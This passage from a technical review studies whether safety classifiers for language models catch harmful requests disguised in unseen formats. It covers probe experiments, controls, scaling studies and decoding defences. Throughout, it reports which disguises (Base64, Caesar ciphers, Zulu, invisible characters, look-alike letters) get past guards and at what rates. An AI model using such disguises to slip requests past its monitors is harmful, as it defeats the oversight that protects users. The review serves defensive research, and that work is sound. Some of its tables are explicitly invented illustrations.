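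All these detectors rely on style, which differs between languages even when two programs do the same thing. A guard classifies requests by content, and the words that convey it can be identical in Python and Go. The drops may therefore be larger than a guard's would be on ordinary code.

One of Chauhan and Nur's methods would make a useful second control. They trained a detector to give the same answer before and after names, quoted strings and numbers were replaced with placeholders. This replacement removes most of the words that make a request harmful but keeps some of its style. If a guard still flags a request after the tester has replaced its names and strings and removed its comments, the guard is probably reacting to the format.

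### Security knowledge across languages

Research on secure code generation is the least relevant to the question, because it involves no classifier and, in the two studies here, no extra training. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) presents CodeGuarder, a system that finds relevant security advice and adds it to the prompt before a model writes code. The advice covered C, C++, Java and Python, and the researchers also tested the system on C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust. The table gives the average share of generated code that passed a security check, without and with CodeGuarder.

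| Condition | Covered languages | Uncovered languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 60.8% → 73.1% | 55.4% → 64.0% |
| Attacker plants vulnerable examples for the model to copy | 50.6% → 66.5% | 43.0% → 52.1% |

The paper reports the second row as improvements of 31.53% and 21.26%, but these are relative to the starting rates, and the gains are 16 and 9 percentage points. The gain in uncovered languages was about 0.7 times the gain in covered ones in ordinary use and 0.6 times under attack. These ratios resemble a transfer ratio, but each group of languages had its own programming tasks, so task differences could explain part of the gap.

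PHP gained the most in ordinary use, rising from 61.1% to 74.7%, and Rust the least, from 54.0% to 57.8%. Being a systems language like C and C++, which the advice covered, did not help Rust much. Some advice for C may be of little use in Rust, whose compiler already prevents many of the memory errors common in C.

*RESCUE* (2025) also draws on security knowledge from Python, C and C++. It improved results on Go and JavaScript by 4 to 21 percentage points across three models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V3 on Go. In both studies, the models could presumably already read and write the new languages and needed only the security advice. A small guard may have been pretrained on much less code, so it could have difficulty reading the language as well as judging the request.

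## Finding out why a guard missed an unseen format

A guard can miss a harmful request in an unseen format because it fails to recover the request's content (a reading failure) or because it recovers the content but still labels the request "safe" (a decision failure). Both failures lower recall equally, but they need different remedies.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Labelled examples teach a guard which content to block, so they can fix a decision failure, where the guard's activations already contain the content and only the verdict is wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that a better decision rule can't fix a reading failure, because the activations don't contain the content. In that case, the operator has to decode the text before passing it to the guard, or use a guard that can read the format.

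Training on labelled examples can raise a guard's recall even if the guard still can't read the disguised text. *DecipherGuard* tested Llama Guard on ten kinds of attack, including requests in Base64, a Caesar cipher and Zulu. The guard blocked 58% of the attacks on its own, 76% with an added step that decoded or translated the text, and 92% when it was instead fine-tuned on jailbreak prompts, with no decoding. Even if the fine-tuned guard blocked every attack of the other seven kinds, it must have blocked at least 72% of the requests in Base64, Caesar and Zulu. It may have learned to read some of these, or only to treat such text as harmful. The results can't be used to distinguish these explanations because none of the harmless prompts in the test were disguised.

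There is good evidence of decision failures in guards, though not on encoded text. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested three guards on pairs of records of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The records in each pair were identical except that one left out information from the description of the tool the agent called, which made the call unsafe. The guards' outputs identified the unsafe record no better than chance, but a single direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the description of a tool the agent never called, the ranking fell to near chance, so the direction was not just responding to missing text.

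Training on these records with labels helped. An open 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them averaged an F1 of 84 out of 100 on six benchmarks, compared with 62 for the best released guard. But the fine-tuned model had an advantage, because it was trained on examples from the same benchmarks.

Some cases fall between the two failures. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote harmful English requests to be less explicit. The harm signal inside Qwen3Guard, an open guard, weakened, and the guard flagged fewer requests. Fine-tuning on labelled rewrites, both harmful and harmless, raised recall from 24% to 89% on the indirect requests that the guarded model would answer, and strengthened the harm signal on those requests. Labels can therefore improve a guard's reading of a request as well as its decision, at least in plain English that its underlying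 model already understands, but a cipher that the model cannot decode is a much harder case.

### Reading the guard's activations

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two failures in Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and WildGuard, which has 7 billion. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the guard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless plain-language prompts and record its activations at each of its 32 layers. Do this at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.
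2. For each of the 64 combinations of layer and position, fit a linear probe that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.
3. Run the guard on the same 200 prompts in one of 19 encodings, and apply the probes without refitting them.
4. Take the guard's verdict from the same run.
5. Compare the probe's reading with the verdict for each prompt.

The probe was trained only on plain text, so if it works on encoded text, the guard may represent both similarly. Zhang and colleagues measure the probe's performance by AUROC, the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt gets the higher probe score (chance is 0.5). For each encoding, they use the layer and position with the highest AUROC.

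To classify single prompts, they count a prompt as "read" if its probe score is higher than that of 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding. The encoding and its wrapper affect both groups, so neither should decide the result by itself. Each harmful prompt then falls into one of four cells:

| | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Blocked on content | Decision failure |
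| Probe finds none | Possible reaction to format | Possible reading failure |

The bottom row depends on a negative result, which is weak evidence. A linear probe can miss content that the guard represents in a more complicated way or at another position. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a simple example in which a typo disrupts a probe that reads the activations at that token, but the activations settle a few tokens later. Zhang and colleagues therefore label an encoding "unmeasured" if the probe fails their controls, rather than concluding that the guard did not read it.

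### How the controls shrank the result

A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on prompts from familiar datasets. When they replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still classified most of the prompts as harmful, and accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points. Accuracy largely recovered when they reworded the harmless versions, because the probes had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

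Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using harmless prompts on the same topics, then added controls for other shortcuts. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings passed at each stage. The numbers in brackets show how many passed even though the guard's base model, the general-purpose model it was built on, could not decode them at all.

| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
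| Ordinary significance test | 17 (at least 10) | 12 (at least 7) |
| Test matched for length | 6 (1) | 7 (3) |
| Floor from unreadable encodings added | 4 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Held-out prompts added | 3 (0) | 4 (0) |

The ordinary test shuffles the harmful and harmless labels 200 times and records the best AUROC among the 64 combinations each time. An encoding passes if its best AUROC with the real labels is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. This corrects for choosing the best combination, but not for the difference in length between harmful and harmless prompts, so an encoding can pass even if the probe only tracks length.

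In the length-matched test, the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. This kept the link between length and harm in the shuffled data, so a probe could not pass the test by using length alone. The test removed 11 of the 17 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 5 of the 12 for WildGuard.

The floor asks how well the probe does when there is presumably nothing to read. It comes from the encodings that the base model never managed to restate, 12 for Llama Guard 3 and 14 for WildGuard:

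floor = mean AUROC on those encodings + 2 × their standard deviation

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses a similar idea. It compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on one that has no linguistic meaning. The bracketed numbers in the table count the same unreadable encodings that set the floor, so the control excludes them almost by definition. The zeros in the third row are therefore not independent evidence that the floor works.

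The last control checks whether the probe memorised individual requests. The probe was fitted on plain-text versions of the same 200 requests that appear in the encoded prompts. With so few examples, it can fit each one individually, so it might recognise a particular request in encoded form instead of detecting harm. Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe on half of the requests, tested it on encoded versions of the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. For Llama Guard 3, the AUROC on text in full-width letters (wide versions of ordinary characters) fell to 0.706, just under the floor of 0.707. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the splits, so the researchers counted this encoding as unmeasured.

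The floor could not have detected the memory effect. Familiar requests raised AUROC by 0.15 to 0.24 in seven combinations of guard and encoding, all with encodings that only alter or add characters, but by less than 0.05 on the unreadable encodings. The probe can recognise an encoded request only if the guard's activations preserve something distinctive about it, which is unlikely when the guard cannot read the text. A tester who uses such a floor therefore still needs held-out requests.

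The wrapper control then ruled out combining marks for WildGuard, leaving three encodings for each guard: invisible characters, look-alike letters and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues treat reversed word order only as a check on the method, because it leaves every word readable.

### A cipher that seemed to be read

The most striking result in the first analysis was false. The probe suggested that Llama Guard 3 had read 77% of the harmful prompts in one Caesar cipher, even though the guard blocked none of them. A developer who believed this would have concluded that the guard could already read the cipher and needed only more labelled examples.

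But the guard's base model could not restate any prompt in that cipher. The cipher had passed the length-matched test with the lowest *p*-value that 200 shuffles can produce. It still passed when the researchers changed the width of the length groups, and only the floor excluded it. WildGuard had three similar false results, with rates of 66%, 69% and 76%, all on encodings that its base model could not decode.

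Errors of this kind are largest where the guard blocks least. If the probe's reading and the verdict are roughly independent,

share read and passed ≈ share the probe counts as read × (1 − block rate)

When the guard blocks nothing, every prompt that the probe wrongly marks as read counts as a decision failure. Even a probe that learned nothing would mark about 25 of 100 harmful prompts as read, because about 25% of harmless prompts score above the threshold. A high reading rate with no blocking should therefore make a tester suspicious of the probe.

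### What survived

Llama Guard 3 apparently read and passed about 8 of 100 harmful prompts with invisible characters inserted, and WildGuard about 7. Without held-out requests, the counts were 17 and 23. The ranges in the table cover 95% of the random splits. The last column shows how many passed prompts would count as read if the probe scored them just like harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report this column, but it follows from their threshold.

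| Guard and disguise | Passed (of 100) | Read and passed | Expected from the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, invisible characters | 17 | 8.1 (2 to 16) | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, look-alike letters | 8 | 3.3 (0 to 8) | 2.0 |
| WildGuard, invisible characters | 29 | 6.8 (2 to 14) | 7.3 |
| WildGuard, look-alike letters | 25 | 4.1 (0 to 10) | 6.3 |

Llama Guard 3's count for invisible characters is about twice what the threshold would produce, which is some evidence of decision failures, but WildGuard's is no higher than the threshold would produce. Zhang and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds, because a probe tested on new requests misses some that the guard has read. They may be right, but WildGuard's count is still weak evidence that it read the particular prompts it passed. The AUROC results are firmer evidence that harmful content is recoverable from both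 guards' activations across the whole set of prompts with invisible characters.

Llama Guard 3 blocked 2 of 100 prompts in ROT13, and neither guard blocked any other prompt in a true cipher or standard encoding. No measurement shows whether the guards could decode the prompts they missed. Where the base model cannot decode the text, a decoding failure is the more likely explanation for the miss, but the probe results do not establish this.

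There was little sign that the guard blocked prompts for their format alone. In the encodings that passed the controls, at most 1 of 100 harmful prompts was blocked without the probe finding harmful content. But this count uses a probe that had already seen the requests, and a lenient threshold at which the probe also finds harmful content in half of all harmless prompts. With new requests and the usual threshold, the count rises to between 7 and 26. A probe that misses some harmful content inflates this higher count, so the true number could be anywhere between the two estimates.

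Block rates on harmless prompts suggest that format has some influence on what a guard blocks. Llama Guard 3 blocked 23 of 100 harmless prompts in plain text but 53 of 100 in full-width letters. It also blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts in full-width letters, so it still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, though less well than in plain text. WildGuard blocked none of the harmful prompts in full-width letters.

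These results cover two guards and one set of English prompts, and none of the 19 encodings is a programming language or markup. The AUROC values that passed exceed their floors by only 0.05 to 0.14, so another confound as large as the memory effect could erase some of these margins.

### What an intervention would add

The probe shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not whether the guard uses that information to reach a verdict. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues proposed removing the direction the probe found, but did not try it.

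Removing one direction is probably not enough. For activations *h* and a probe direction *w* of length 1, the usual operation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

If the model stores the same information in two places, this deletes only one copy. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested the operation on small sequence models that tracked simple states, such as the number of open brackets. A new probe fitted after the deletion was as accurate as the original in nearly every case. Because the information was still there, a change in the model's output could not show whether the model needed it.

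Jiang recommends a more thorough method, which *Amnesic Probing* (2020) had already used to study language models. The researcher deletes one probe direction after another, as Youstra and colleagues did with the CIFR probe, but continues until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting that many directions could damage any model, so the researcher also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison. In two small pretrained models, targeted deletion removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while random deletion removed less than 3%.

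The researcher should measure the change in the guard's score as well as its verdict, because a missed prompt already has the verdict "safe". If the deletion lowers the score of plain harmful prompts but barely changes the score of the encoded ones that the guard missed, the guard uses the content in plain text but not in the encoding. This is a decision failure in the full sense. If the score falls in both cases, the guard was using the encoded content, but too weakly to reach the threshold.

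A researcher can also add a harm direction and see whether the guard starts to block. The direction should come from other prompts, as in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text. For prompt pair *i* out of *N*, the direction to add would be

*d*ᵢ = average over all pairs *j* ≠ *i* of (activations on the harmful prompt − activations on the harmless prompt)

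Adding a direction to a guard's activations can change its verdict even if the direction doesn't represent harm. Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect versions of harmful requests to Qwen3Guard's activations. This raised the share of indirect requests it flagged from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. A random direction of equal size had no effect. But a direction computed only from blunt and indirect versions of *harmless* requests raised the rate to 96%, so most of the effect came from apparent bluntness. A test on encoded text should therefore apply the same change to the benign twins. If the guard starts flagging those as well, the change has only made it more likely to flag requests in general.

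### A cheaper first check

Before fitting any probes, a tester can ask the guard's base model to restate the encoded text in plain language. The guard usually cannot do this, because its fixed prompt format allows only a verdict. The tester also needs a sample of texts in the unseen format and a way to score the answers.

The sample should be harmless so that the model doesn't refuse the task. Maskey and colleagues also used harmless text when they measured decryption. For ciphers and encodings, the tester should ask for only the decoded text. For SQL or Rust, the tester can ask the model to describe the request in plain English, then have someone compare the description with the original.

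Requiring a decoded answer to match the original text exactly is too strict. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule counted genuine decodings as failures, so they also accepted answers that contained the original text, or that had at least 75% similar characters and 60% of the same content words. The content-word threshold matters because two requests can share a long opening phrase and differ only in the harmful part. They also flagged answers that only copied the ciphertext.

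The tester can then compare the restatement rate with the guard's results. If the guard can read whatever its base model can restate,

share read and passed ≥ share restated − recall

The table gives three invented results.

| Restated by base model | Harmful flagged | Benign twins flagged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% | Reading failure |
| 85% | 20% | 3% | Mostly decision failures |
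| 2% | 70% | 68% | Reaction to the format or wrapper |

In the second row, the guard would have read at least 65 of every 100 harmful requests and still passed them. More labelled examples are therefore worth trying, and so is a probe or intervention if the training would be expensive.

The assumption behind this calculation can fail because a model that restates text can work through it one letter at a time, while a guard that answers immediately cannot. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a Caesar cipher by writing out every letter substitution. Asking for only the decoded text reduces this advantage but does not remove it, so a high restatement rate makes a decision failure plausible but does not prove it.

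A low decoding rate can also mislead, because a guard may need only the gist of a request to recognise harm. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* found that Mistral models partly understood Morse code but decrypted it poorly. A guard may also have learned to read some formats during its own training, although this is less likely for formats that its developer held out.

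The tester should repeat the check for every cipher key, because a model may decode a common key and fail on a neighbouring one, as GPT-4 did in *Embers of Autoregression*.

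## Testing whether a larger classifier or more training formats helps

A larger guard might catch more requests in unseen formats because its underlying model can read more of them. Training on more formats might teach a guard to judge content in any notation it can already read. A larger guard costs more to run on every request, and each new training format adds the cost of converting examples and checking them. In most published comparisons, larger guards and more varied training data improve recall, but the results rarely show which disguises are caught more often.

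### Three scaling experiments at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues ran three experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, changing one factor in each.

| Factor changed | Range | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the guard | Five sizes, from XS to XL | Amount of training data and training settings |
| Amount of training data | From about 1/64 of the full set to all of it | Guard model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
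| Number of transformations | 1 to 66 for the input guard, 0 to 11 for the output guard | Amount of training text, at a quarter of the full set |

They measured recall at fixed limits on false positives, both for all their jailbreak attempts and for the held-out ones. Recall rose consistently with guard size, substantially with more data, and generally with more transformations. The paper presents these results in curves and prose, without a table of values.

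Larger input guards also had a smaller generalization gap (the difference between recall on all attempts and recall on held-out ones). The output guard had no such gap because its recall was higher on the held-out attempts, for the reasons given earlier.

A shrinking gap between a guard's catch rates on all attempts and on held-out ones is useful to an operator, but it can exaggerate how well the guard generalizes. Suppose a small guard catches 60% of all attempts and 50% of held-out ones, while a large guard catches 95% and 92%. The gap falls from 10 points to 3, but the small guard misses held-out attempts 1.25 times as often as attempts overall, and the large guard misses them 1.6 times as often. The large guard catches far more of the new disguises, but they make up a larger share of its misses. If the full set includes the held-out attempts, the plotted gap also understates the gap between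 familiar and unfamiliar disguises, by half if there are equal numbers of each.

The transformation experiment comes closest to testing whether more training formats help. The total amount of training text stayed the same, so the gain must come from variety, even with fewer examples of each transformation. It is unclear what kind of variety helped, because the transformations include translation and paraphrase and the paper does not break the results down by format. Recall on held-out attempts could have risen without any improvement on ciphers. A longer list of transformations is also more likely to include a close relative of a held-out one, in which case the curve would partly measure the sibling gain described earlier.

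A larger input guard might also be better at following its instruction to flag coded communication whatever the content. Few of the harmless prompts in the main experiment are likely to be in a cipher, so if the false-positive limits came from those same prompts, this extra flagging would raise measured recall with no increase in measured false positives.

More training attacks do not always help. Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality examples from automated attack generation may make a guard worse. They recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They describe this advice as practical experience that they did not always confirm with controlled experiments. The same caution applies to careless conversions into other formats.

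Training can also matter more than size. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned guards from Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the held-out attempts, these guards did better than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received only instructions or up to 32 examples in its prompt.

### Adding ciphers to a probe's training

Youstra and colleagues tested how adding training ciphers affects the CIFR probe, which reads the activations of models that have already learned the cipher. They first trained the probe on plain text, then added ASCII codes, two keys of the Walnut letter substitution, and StartSpeak, one after another. They report that the probe trained only on plain text had "limited ability" to detect harm in new ciphers and that adding a single cipher family brought a "dramatic improvement".

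The chart shows a much smaller change than this suggests. Its vertical axis starts at 93% accuracy, so the improvement is at most about 7 percentage points. The results for the last three additions fall within an enlarged panel that runs from 99% to 100%.

Whether 7 points is a large gain depends on how many of the test prompts were in ciphers. If the plain-text probe was wrong on 7% of all prompts and every error was a missed ciphered request, then

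share of ciphered requests missed = 7% ÷ share of test prompts in a cipher

If ciphered requests made up a tenth of the test, the probe would have missed 70% of them, and adding ASCII codes to its training data could have greatly improved its performance on ciphers. If they made up the whole test, it would have missed only 7%, which means it would have worked well on ciphers before being trained on any.

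The second case would be more interesting for transfer, because a probe trained only on plain text cannot have learned from its labels to flag prompts just for being ciphered. The probe could first learn that shortcut, described earlier, when the researchers added ASCII codes, which is also when accuracy improved most. The curve therefore cannot show whether the probe got better at detecting harm or started to detect ciphers.

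The later steps are also less varied than the chart's labels suggest. StartSpeak is the only addition that does more than replace characters one at a time, and it came last, when accuracy was already above 99%. Adding the ciphers in several orders would show how much each one contributes. The researchers would also need to keep the total number of examples fixed, because otherwise a gain from more data could look like a gain from more ciphers.

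### Size within guard families

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tests 15 guards on the same Russian requests, in plain form and under the eight disguises described earlier. Comparing two unrelated guards shows little about the effect of size because their training data also differs, but three families in the test come in more than one size. The table gives the harm gap for disguised requests.

| Guard | Parameters | Plain harmful missed | Disguised harmful missed | Disguised harmless flagged | Harm gap |
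|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% | 67 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% | 78 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% | 80 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 5% | 64 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% | 76 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 32% | 27% | 13% | 60 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 38% | 8% | 54 points |

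For Qwen3Guard, most of the benefit of a larger model came between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and much of it was a drop in false alarms. There was no sign that larger versions handled disguises better. Disguising harmful requests raised the share missed by 7 percentage points for the smallest version, 9 for the middle one and 7 for the largest.

With YuFeng-XGuard, by contrast, larger size seems to have helped with the disguises. The two sizes are almost equally good on plain requests, but the disguises raised the small version's miss rate by 19 points and the large version's by 11.

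The larger Llama Guard 3 missed more disguised requests than the smaller one. It also flagged fewer harmless ones, so part of the difference is that it flags fewer requests overall. A fair comparison would set each guard's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, but the developers used each guard's own verdicts. Both sizes missed fewer disguised requests than plain ones, which suggests that disguise itself made them more likely to flag a request. Llama Guard 4, a later model with 12 billion parameters, showed this pattern more strongly. It missed 38% of the plain harmful requests and 16% of the disguised ones, but it flagged 24% of the disguised harmless requests.

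The test contains eight versions of each of about 345 harmful requests. The margin of error on the difference between two guards is roughly 2 points if a guard's results on those versions are independent, and roughly 6 if a guard tends to catch or miss all eight. The 10-point improvement for YuFeng-XGuard is probably real, but the 3-point difference between the two larger versions of Qwen3Guard could be due to chance. The developers ran each guard only once, and a second training run at the same size could give a different result. Three training runs of their own guard averaged an F1 of 0.844 on disguised requests, with a spread of 0.011.

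None of these numbers measures transfer, because the disguises used to train these three families are unknown and may include some of the eight tested. The table shows how robust the guards are to disguised Russian text, which an operator may care about just as much, but it can't show whether a larger guard does better on formats absent from its training.

Training on the disguises can matter more than a large difference in size. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on five of the eight disguises. It missed 13% of disguised harmful requests and flagged 13% of harmless ones, for a harm gap of 74 points. OpenGuardrails, the largest guard in the comparison at 15 billion parameters, missed 40% and flagged 3%, for a harm gap of 57 points. The comparison favours HiveTraceGuard-Pro because its developers wrote the test.

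Other recent results also suggest that size alone is a weak predictor of guard performance. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter guard that came within 1.4 points of the best average F1 on ordinary safety benchmarks, in a comparison with guards 10 to 40 times its size. Those benchmarks contain mostly readable text, so being able to decode more would not raise a larger model's score.

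*UniGuard* (2026) tests generalization more directly. Its developers trained guards from the 0.6-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, then tested them on safety tasks presented in formats absent from their training. The larger versions were only marginally better than the smallest, and the 8-billion version did not consistently beat the 4-billion one. *UniGuard* concludes that "cross-format" generalization depends more on the structure of the training signal than on size alone. But "format" here means how the safety task is presented, and the underlying model could presumably read every word. The conclusion may not hold for ciphers, which models often struggle to read.

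### How labels and model size trade off for probes

The most systematic scaling results are for probes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, using 32 to a million labelled examples. They measured each probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

With plenty of labels, the error settles at a floor that depends on the size of the model whose activations the probe reads. For a model with *N* billion parameters,

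floor(*N*) = *A* × *N*<sup>−α</sup>

On a task that asks whether a statement is true, the Qwen2.5 models gave *A* = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore cuts the floor by about 14%. With *D* labels, the expected error is

error(*N*, *D*) = floor(*N*) + (0.5 − floor(*N*)) × *B* ÷ (*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *B* = 3,400 for these models. The second term is the part of the error that more labels can remove. It shrinks faster for larger models because *D* is multiplied by √*N*. The table gives the error that the formula predicts for two sizes.

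| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The predicted error of a 7-billion-parameter model never falls below about 0.10, however many labels are used, but that of a 70-billion-parameter model does with 10,000 labels. The formula is approximate. It typically deviated from the measurements by 0.03, and its constants differ between tasks and model families. When Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

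One of the six tasks disguises requests by placing each harmful request and its harmless twin in the same wrapper. Of the 261 wrappers, 257 are jailbreak templates that leave the request readable, and four are encodings such as ROT13. If the wrappers appear equally often, encodings make up 1.5% of the examples, so a probe could fail on all of them with little effect on its overall error. Wu and Wei also varied the number of labels but not the number of encodings. Their laws are a good reason to expect size and data to interact, but they include no estimate of how a probe would do on an encoding absent from its training.

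In these laws, *N* is the size of the model whose activations the probe reads. A probe fitted to the guarded model gains from every increase in that model's size, but a separate guard gets this benefit only if the operator enlarges it too. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a fixed set of jailbreaks, probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers while adding negligible computation, and that combining the two could work better than using either alone.

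### Reading ability relative to the guarded model

Whether a guard is large enough depends on its size relative to the model it guards, because guarded models get larger too. The table gives the full results of the test in which Youstra and colleagues taught four models Walnut52 and asked them science questions in it.

| Model | Correct in plain text | Correct in the cipher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
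| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 24% | 59 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% | 45% | 45 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.8% | 61% | 34 points |
| GPT-4 | 96.3% | 70% | 26 points |

The score rose by 13 points in plain text and 46 points in the cipher from the weakest model to the strongest. Two models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can therefore differ widely in what they can decode. A small guard may classify plain requests nearly as well as a large one but still be unable to decode much of what the guarded model can.

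A tester can express this as a ratio:

relative reading ability = share of requests that both models can read ÷ share that the guarded model can read

Suppose the guarded model can read 20% of requests in some cipher and the guard can read half of those, or 10% of all requests. After the operator upgrades both models, the guarded model reads 70% and the guard reads 30%, all of which the guarded model can also read. The guard reads three times as many requests as before, but its relative reading ability has fallen from 50% to 43%, and the share of requests that only the guarded model can read has grown from 10% to 40%.

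The size curve in *Constitutional Classifiers* has limited application because the guards grew while the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. If the guarded model had grown at the same rate, it would have been open to attacks in formats that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not use, and the guards' recall might have risen less or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. For a given format, the practical question is how much of the text that the guarded model understands the guard can also read. A tester can estimate this by running the restatement check from the previous section on the guard's base model and the guarded model, using the same harmless texts. Even if the base model restates nearly as many texts correctly as the guarded model, the guard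 may still have low recall, because it can misclassify text it understands.

### An experiment that crosses size with training formats

None of these studies varied both the size of a separate guard and the number of formats it was trained on, then tested it on formats left out of training. Changing one factor at a time cannot show whether its effect depends on the other. Extra formats might help only guards that can read the new notation, or they might help small guards most because large ones already generalize from a few formats.

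The twelve formats in six families from the earlier design would be enough for a first test. The developer takes three sizes of one model series, to keep pretraining as similar as possible, and trains guards of each size on zero, one, three or five whole families (zero, two, six or ten formats). The developer then tests each guard on every family it did not train on.

The total number of examples must stay the same. One way to do this is to take 12,000 requests, half of them harmful, and write each in only one format.

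| Training formats | Examples per format | Guards per size and seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all 12,000 left in plain language) | n/a | 1 |
| 2 (one family) | 6,000 | 6 |
| 6 (three families) | 2,000 | 6 |
| 10 (five families) | 1,200 | 6 |

Each request and its benign twin get the same format. The six guards in each row train on different sets of families, chosen so that every family is left out equally often. Otherwise, the effect of a lucky choice of training formats could be mistaken for the effect of training on more of them. With three guard sizes and three random seeds, the experiment requires 171 training runs.

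All the guards should also train on the same plain-language data. The developer can then set each guard's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on harmless plain-language prompts, since plain language is the only format that all the guards have trained on. As in any transfer test, the tester should also count false positives on the held-out formats and include only requests that the guarded model can read.

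The main outcome is the transfer gap, the difference between recall on training formats and recall on held-out formats. The results below are invented. Each cell gives the two recall figures and the gap.

| Guard | 2 training formats | 6 training formats | 10 training formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 90% / 25% / 65 points | 86% / 30% / 56 points | 84% / 33% / 51 points |
| Largest | 95% / 40% / 55 points | 94% / 58% / 36 points | 93% / 70% / 23 points |

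Training on ten formats instead of two narrows the gap by 14 points for the smallest guard and 32 for the largest. For the smallest guard, 6 of the 14 points come from doing worse on the training formats, which now have fewer examples each. The other 8 come from catching more requests in new formats, compared with 30 for the largest guard. In this example, adding formats helps the largest guard much more than the smallest, so the developer can't choose size and training formats separately.

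Separate results for each family would show which ones account for the gain. A large guard might catch more requests in Rust and SQL with every added training format but still catch almost none in ciphers. Running the restatement check on each base model would then help explain why. If a larger guard catches more only in formats that its base model can restate and smaller ones cannot, size is probably helping it read the requests. If recall also rises in formats that every base model can restate, size is probably improving its decisions as well.

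Because there are only six families, the developer should resample whole families, as well as requests and seeds, when calculating uncertainty. A difference of a few points between neighbouring cells would mean little. A developer who cannot do all 171 runs could test only the smallest and largest guards, each trained on either two or ten formats. With three seeds, this takes 72 runs and still shows whether extra formats help the larger guard more. If the guarded model is later replaced, the guards don't need retraining. The tester only has to check which requests the new model can read and rescore the guards on those.

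## Choosing a remedy where transfer fails

Even a large guard trained on many formats will miss harmful requests in some format. If the guard cannot read the format, the operator can decode the text first, send unusual-looking text to a stronger check, or judge the reply instead of the prompt. Adding the format to the training data may help whether the guard cannot read the request or reads it but misjudges it, but the operator can do this only after someone has noticed the problem.

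### Decoding the prompt before the guard reads it

A decoder is a program that reverses a known encoding. An operator can put decoders in front of a guard in four steps:

1. Find passages that might be encoded.
2. Run each decoder on them and keep any output that looks like ordinary language.
3. Give the guard the original prompt and every decoded version.
4. Block the prompt if any version reaches the threshold.

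The guard should still see the original, because a decoder can mistake ordinary text for an encoding and garble it.

*DecipherGuard* describes a simpler arrangement, in which Llama Guard sees only the decoder's output. The program tries Base64 first. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu and, if so, has a translation service turn it into English. It runs any other prompt through the Caesar shifts until a language detector recognises English. With this step and some fine-tuning, the system stopped 94.05% of jailbreak prompts across ten attack types, compared with about 57% for Llama Guard alone. Three of the ten types hide the wording:

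| Format | Llama Guard alone | With decoding and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

These results are not evidence of transfer, because the 940 fine-tuning prompts came from all ten attack types and the decoder covers exactly the three formats in the table. Some test prompts may also share a request with a training prompt. Each of the 1,879 requests appears in ten versions, so if the researchers chose the training versions at random, this overlap affects about 37% of the test prompts.

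The decoder's own contribution is easier to interpret. If it made no difference to the other seven attack types, the rise from 58% to 76% that it produced without fine-tuning means that average recall on the three formats went from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard caught 82% of the same requests in plain English, so decoding recovered most of what the guard had been unable to read. In general, if the guard catches nothing that the decoder fails to decode,

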